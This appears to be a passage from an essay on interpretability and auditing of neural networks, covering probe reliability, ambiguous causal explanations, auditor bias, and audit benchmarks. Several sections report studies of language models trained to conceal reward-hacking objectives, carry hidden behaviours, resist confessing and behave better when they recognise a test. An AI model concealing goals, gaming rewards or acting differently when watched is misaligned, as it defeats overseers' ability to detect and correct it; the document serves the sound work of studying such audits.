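With these figures, the probe is more useful when it fails, because an auditor can then remove a shortcut from the list with little effort. A successful probe barely supports the claim that the network uses the shortcut. Removing entries this way depends on the probe being able to detect the quantity in whatever form the network stores it, and the experiments with moving discs cast doubt on that.

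The result also depends on the starting probability. A sleep rule would save no computation in a standard network, so an auditor might start at 5%. A successful intervention would then raise the probability only to 27%.

The most uncertain figure is the 10% chance that a network passes the intervention while using some other method. If it were 60%, a success would raise the probability from 30% to only 33%. Two studies suggest that networks can pass such tests quite easily.

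### Several explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether the usual tests pick out a single explanation of a network. They trained very small networks to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program could compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

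One of their strategies was to start with candidate algorithms and search for each one in the activations, as an auditor with a list would. They tested each candidate with an interchange intervention, in which the researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies part of the activations from one run into the other. If those activations hold an intermediate value of the algorithm, the network's output should change exactly as the algorithm's output would if that value were changed in the same way.

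Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms on a network with two hidden layers of three units. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the activations. They also tried the reverse, first finding a part of the network that does the whole job and then interpreting it. They found 85 such parts, with an average of more than 500 consistent interpretations each.

The ambiguity increased with the size of the network. In the search that starts from algorithms, the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700 when the hidden layers were widened from two units to five. The ambiguity fell when a network learned several tasks at once, but stopped falling at about four tasks. A chess network has to handle many kinds of position, so it may allow fewer explanations than its size suggests, but nobody can count them in a network that large.

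The second study, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, concerns causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions. In this theory, a network implements an algorithm if some map translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, so that a change to either has the matching effect on the other. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm matches any network that solves the task.

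They also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. The task was to supply the name that completes a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Language models with random weights couldn't do this at all, but with a flexible map they got a perfect score on the interchange test, evidently because the map had learned to do the task itself.

An auditor can guard against this by allowing only simple maps. When Sutter and colleagues used linear maps on a model with 410 million weights, the score rose only as the model learned the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable in a non-linear form. But a simple map can miss something real, as the linear edits did with the moving discs. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way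 to decide how flexible a map to allow.

Testing the map on new cases also helps. The flexible map did badly when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training data. For the warehouse robot, the auditor could fit the map on crates and test it on machine parts.

Another safeguard is to run the whole analysis on networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper lists methods that produce plausible explanations of random networks, including probes, sparse features and causal abstraction. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) describes a related problem in a trained model, where a score meant to locate social bias in particular attention heads depended mostly on the choice of prompt.

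An auditor may not need a unique explanation. If two explanations predict the same failures, the auditor can use either. If their predictions differ, the auditor can test the inputs where they differ, as with the 60-centimetre openings. The ambiguity is a problem mainly when the predictions differ on inputs that nobody thinks to test.

### Bias, missing methods and cost

An auditor who has just read about convex hulls may take every blocked movement as evidence of one. Psychologists study this tendency with a game in which players guess a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers. Suppose the rule is "any increasing numbers" and a player suspects "even numbers that go up by two". If the player tests 8, 10, 12, the answer is yes under both rules, so the player can't tell which is right. Testing 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake, because the answer would be yes even though the sequence breaks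 the suspected rule.

AI auditors have the same weakness. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues gave this game to eleven language models, which often proposed sequences that fitted their own guess. Instructions to counter this raised the share of rules they discovered from 42% to 56%. Writing down in advance what would refute a shortcut, as in step 3, should help an auditor in a similar way, but it probably won't remove the problem, since the models still missed 44% of the rules.

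A method missing from the list is harder to deal with, because a similar method on the list may score well, as could have happened with the undamped springs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers who choose from a short list of candidates report the list as an assumption, not a finding. An auditor should therefore write that a hull explains the robot's errors better than a margin or a blur does, and leave open whether something else explains them better still. Méloux and colleagues point out that there is no systematic way to choose candidate algorithms. A list of engineering shortcuts is one way to choose them, but it leaves out any that engineers didn't write down.

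Pairs of test scenes are quick to make, and the same pairs can be used on many networks. Controls can be quick too. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, several kinds need at most one run of the network per input, and 20 randomised versions are enough for a test at the usual 5% level. Interventions take longer, because someone has to work out where and how to change the activations. It therefore makes sense to run the behavioural tests for every relevant entry on the list and look inside the network only where it makes the predicted error.

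### Audits that start without a list

Most audits of language models don't begin with a list of methods. In 2025, Marks and others trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three succeeded.

A contest between human teams is hard to repeat, because anyone who has learned the answer can't take part again. *AuditBench* replaces the teams with an AI agent. The agent investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools, and ends each investigation with ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. These behaviours range from flattery to a preference for Russia's interests. Using only ordinary conversation, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts.

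Some of the tools read the models' activations. One used sparse features, like those Lin and colleagues studied in Leela, which require no list of candidates. They made little difference to the agent's results overall, but they helped in particular cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts with sparse features and 1 of 16 without.

The best tools used a second model to write many varied prompts and showed the agent how the suspect model continued them, without examining its internals. With the three versions of this tool, the agent succeeded in 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% of its attempts. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On the hardest models, which had learned from examples and had the strongest training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than about two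 percentage points.

Other methods change the suspect model or wait to form a hypothesis. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that retraining a small share of a model's weights on a fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behaviour, even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) has an AI agent observe part of a network before proposing what that part does. Each proposal must be precise enough to refute and take earlier failures into account. Observing first reduces the risk that the auditor sees only what a list suggested, but the agent still has to think of the right hypothesis. An auditor could observe first and then consult the list for shortcuts that would explain the observations.

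### Auditors with and without prior hypotheses

No published experiment appears to have given some auditors of a neural network a catalogue of engineering methods and withheld it from others. The closest test concerns ordinary software. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), Momeu and Sen asked AI agents to audit code that connects Rust programs to older C libraries. They listed nine ways such code goes wrong and gave the list to the agents in only some of the audits.

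Each set of instructions was used in three audits, all with the same model. The table shows how many real defects each audit found that were not already public.

| Instructions | Defects found in each audit |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 18, 0, 14 |
| List of nine hazards | 17, 17, 15 |
| Three kinds of defect to look for, and no others | 7, 1, 5 |
| A target of at least 25 findings | 30, 30, 22 |

The list didn't improve on the best unguided audit, but it made results more consistent. Without it, one agent only repeated known defects and stopped early. Momeu and Sen conclude that the listed hazards do not make agents find more. Telling agents to keep going helped much more than the list did, and agents tended to find less when restricted to a few kinds of defect.

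Naming a category can still make auditors look somewhere they otherwise wouldn't. None of the unguided agents reported unnecessary use of Rust's "unsafe" mode, which switches off some of the language's safety checks. When Momeu and Sen asked agents to look for it, a single audit produced 28 findings, none of them false. These comparisons are rough, because each set of instructions was used in only three audits. Software auditors can also read the code they are checking, so they may need a list less than someone auditing a network's weights does.

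People seem to benefit from suggestions but may also have trouble thinking beyond them. For *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), Park, Barreto and colleagues asked 71 students to make a shopping chatbot fail, in one 12-minute session with AI help and one without. With help, the average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and the average number of kinds of attack each student tried rose from 2.5 to 3.3. The help included both suggested attacks and a tool that pointed out failures, so the improvement may not be due to the suggestions alone. Six students described becoming anchored on the suggestions, for example by writing their own attacks in the same style.

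*AuditBench* contains a similar comparison. In some attempts, the agent could read the results of Petri, an automated tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to test another and a third scores the outcome. These results steered the agent towards certain hypotheses. The agent identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 without Petri's results, but it identified models with a hidden concern for animals in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Overall, its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. With Petri's results, it asked the models about a third as many questions of its own, and in half of the attempts it used those questions to test ideas taken from Petri.

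Prior information can also change a model's audit scores. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues gave Petri's auditor records of how a model had behaved on a related benchmark. This raised the scores for reward hacking, which here means cheating on impossible programming tasks. In one pairing of auditor and model, the average rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. A summary of the benchmark alone produced most of the same effect. Scores for two other behaviours, obeying harmful instructions and giving in to a user who is wrong, did not change consistently. Telling an auditor what to look for can apparently help it provoke that behaviour, so a higher score after such a hint doesn't mean the behaviour is more common in normal use.

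### Methods and aims

A list of engineering methods can help an auditor work out how a network computes a prediction and where that computation fails. This applies to some abilities of language models as well as to robots. For example, an auditor who knows that column addition depends on carrying could test a language model on sums in which a carry passes through many digits.

The list helps much less in finding out what a model aims at. The warehouse robot could judge every collision correctly and still put parcels on the wrong shelf. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, a search for look-ahead would have found the winning line without explaining why the network played something else. Sandmann and colleagues described the network's preference for safer moves using terms from Stockfish's evaluation function. Such a function can serve as a short list of things a chess player might value, but nobody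 has a comparable list for a general-purpose language model.

Audits before release in 2026 mostly examine a model's aims and conduct. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that leading developers and outside evaluators increasingly rely on tools such as Petri, and that the results appear in system cards, the reports published with new models. These audits start from lists of scenarios and types of misconduct rather than methods of computation. A model may also behave better if it recognises the test, and Petri's scenarios usually look less realistic than real use.

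Tools that read activations can also help an auditor. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, these tools regularly showed representations of rule-breaking and concealment while the model was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this. The assessment found no coherent misaligned goals. An auditor can use such representations to detect that something is wrong with a particular action, but would need more evidence to infer a lasting aim.

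An audit that finds no problems can still miss behaviour that appears elsewhere. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. No list of engineering shortcuts would have led an auditor to look for such incidents.

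Auditors may have to examine a model's training as well as the finished model to find evidence about its aims. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that assessors working inside AI companies review samples of the environments in which models train, because some environments may encourage harmful tendencies that are hard to see later. For the warehouse robot, this would mean checking whether training rewarded it for putting parcels in the right place or only for moving them quickly.
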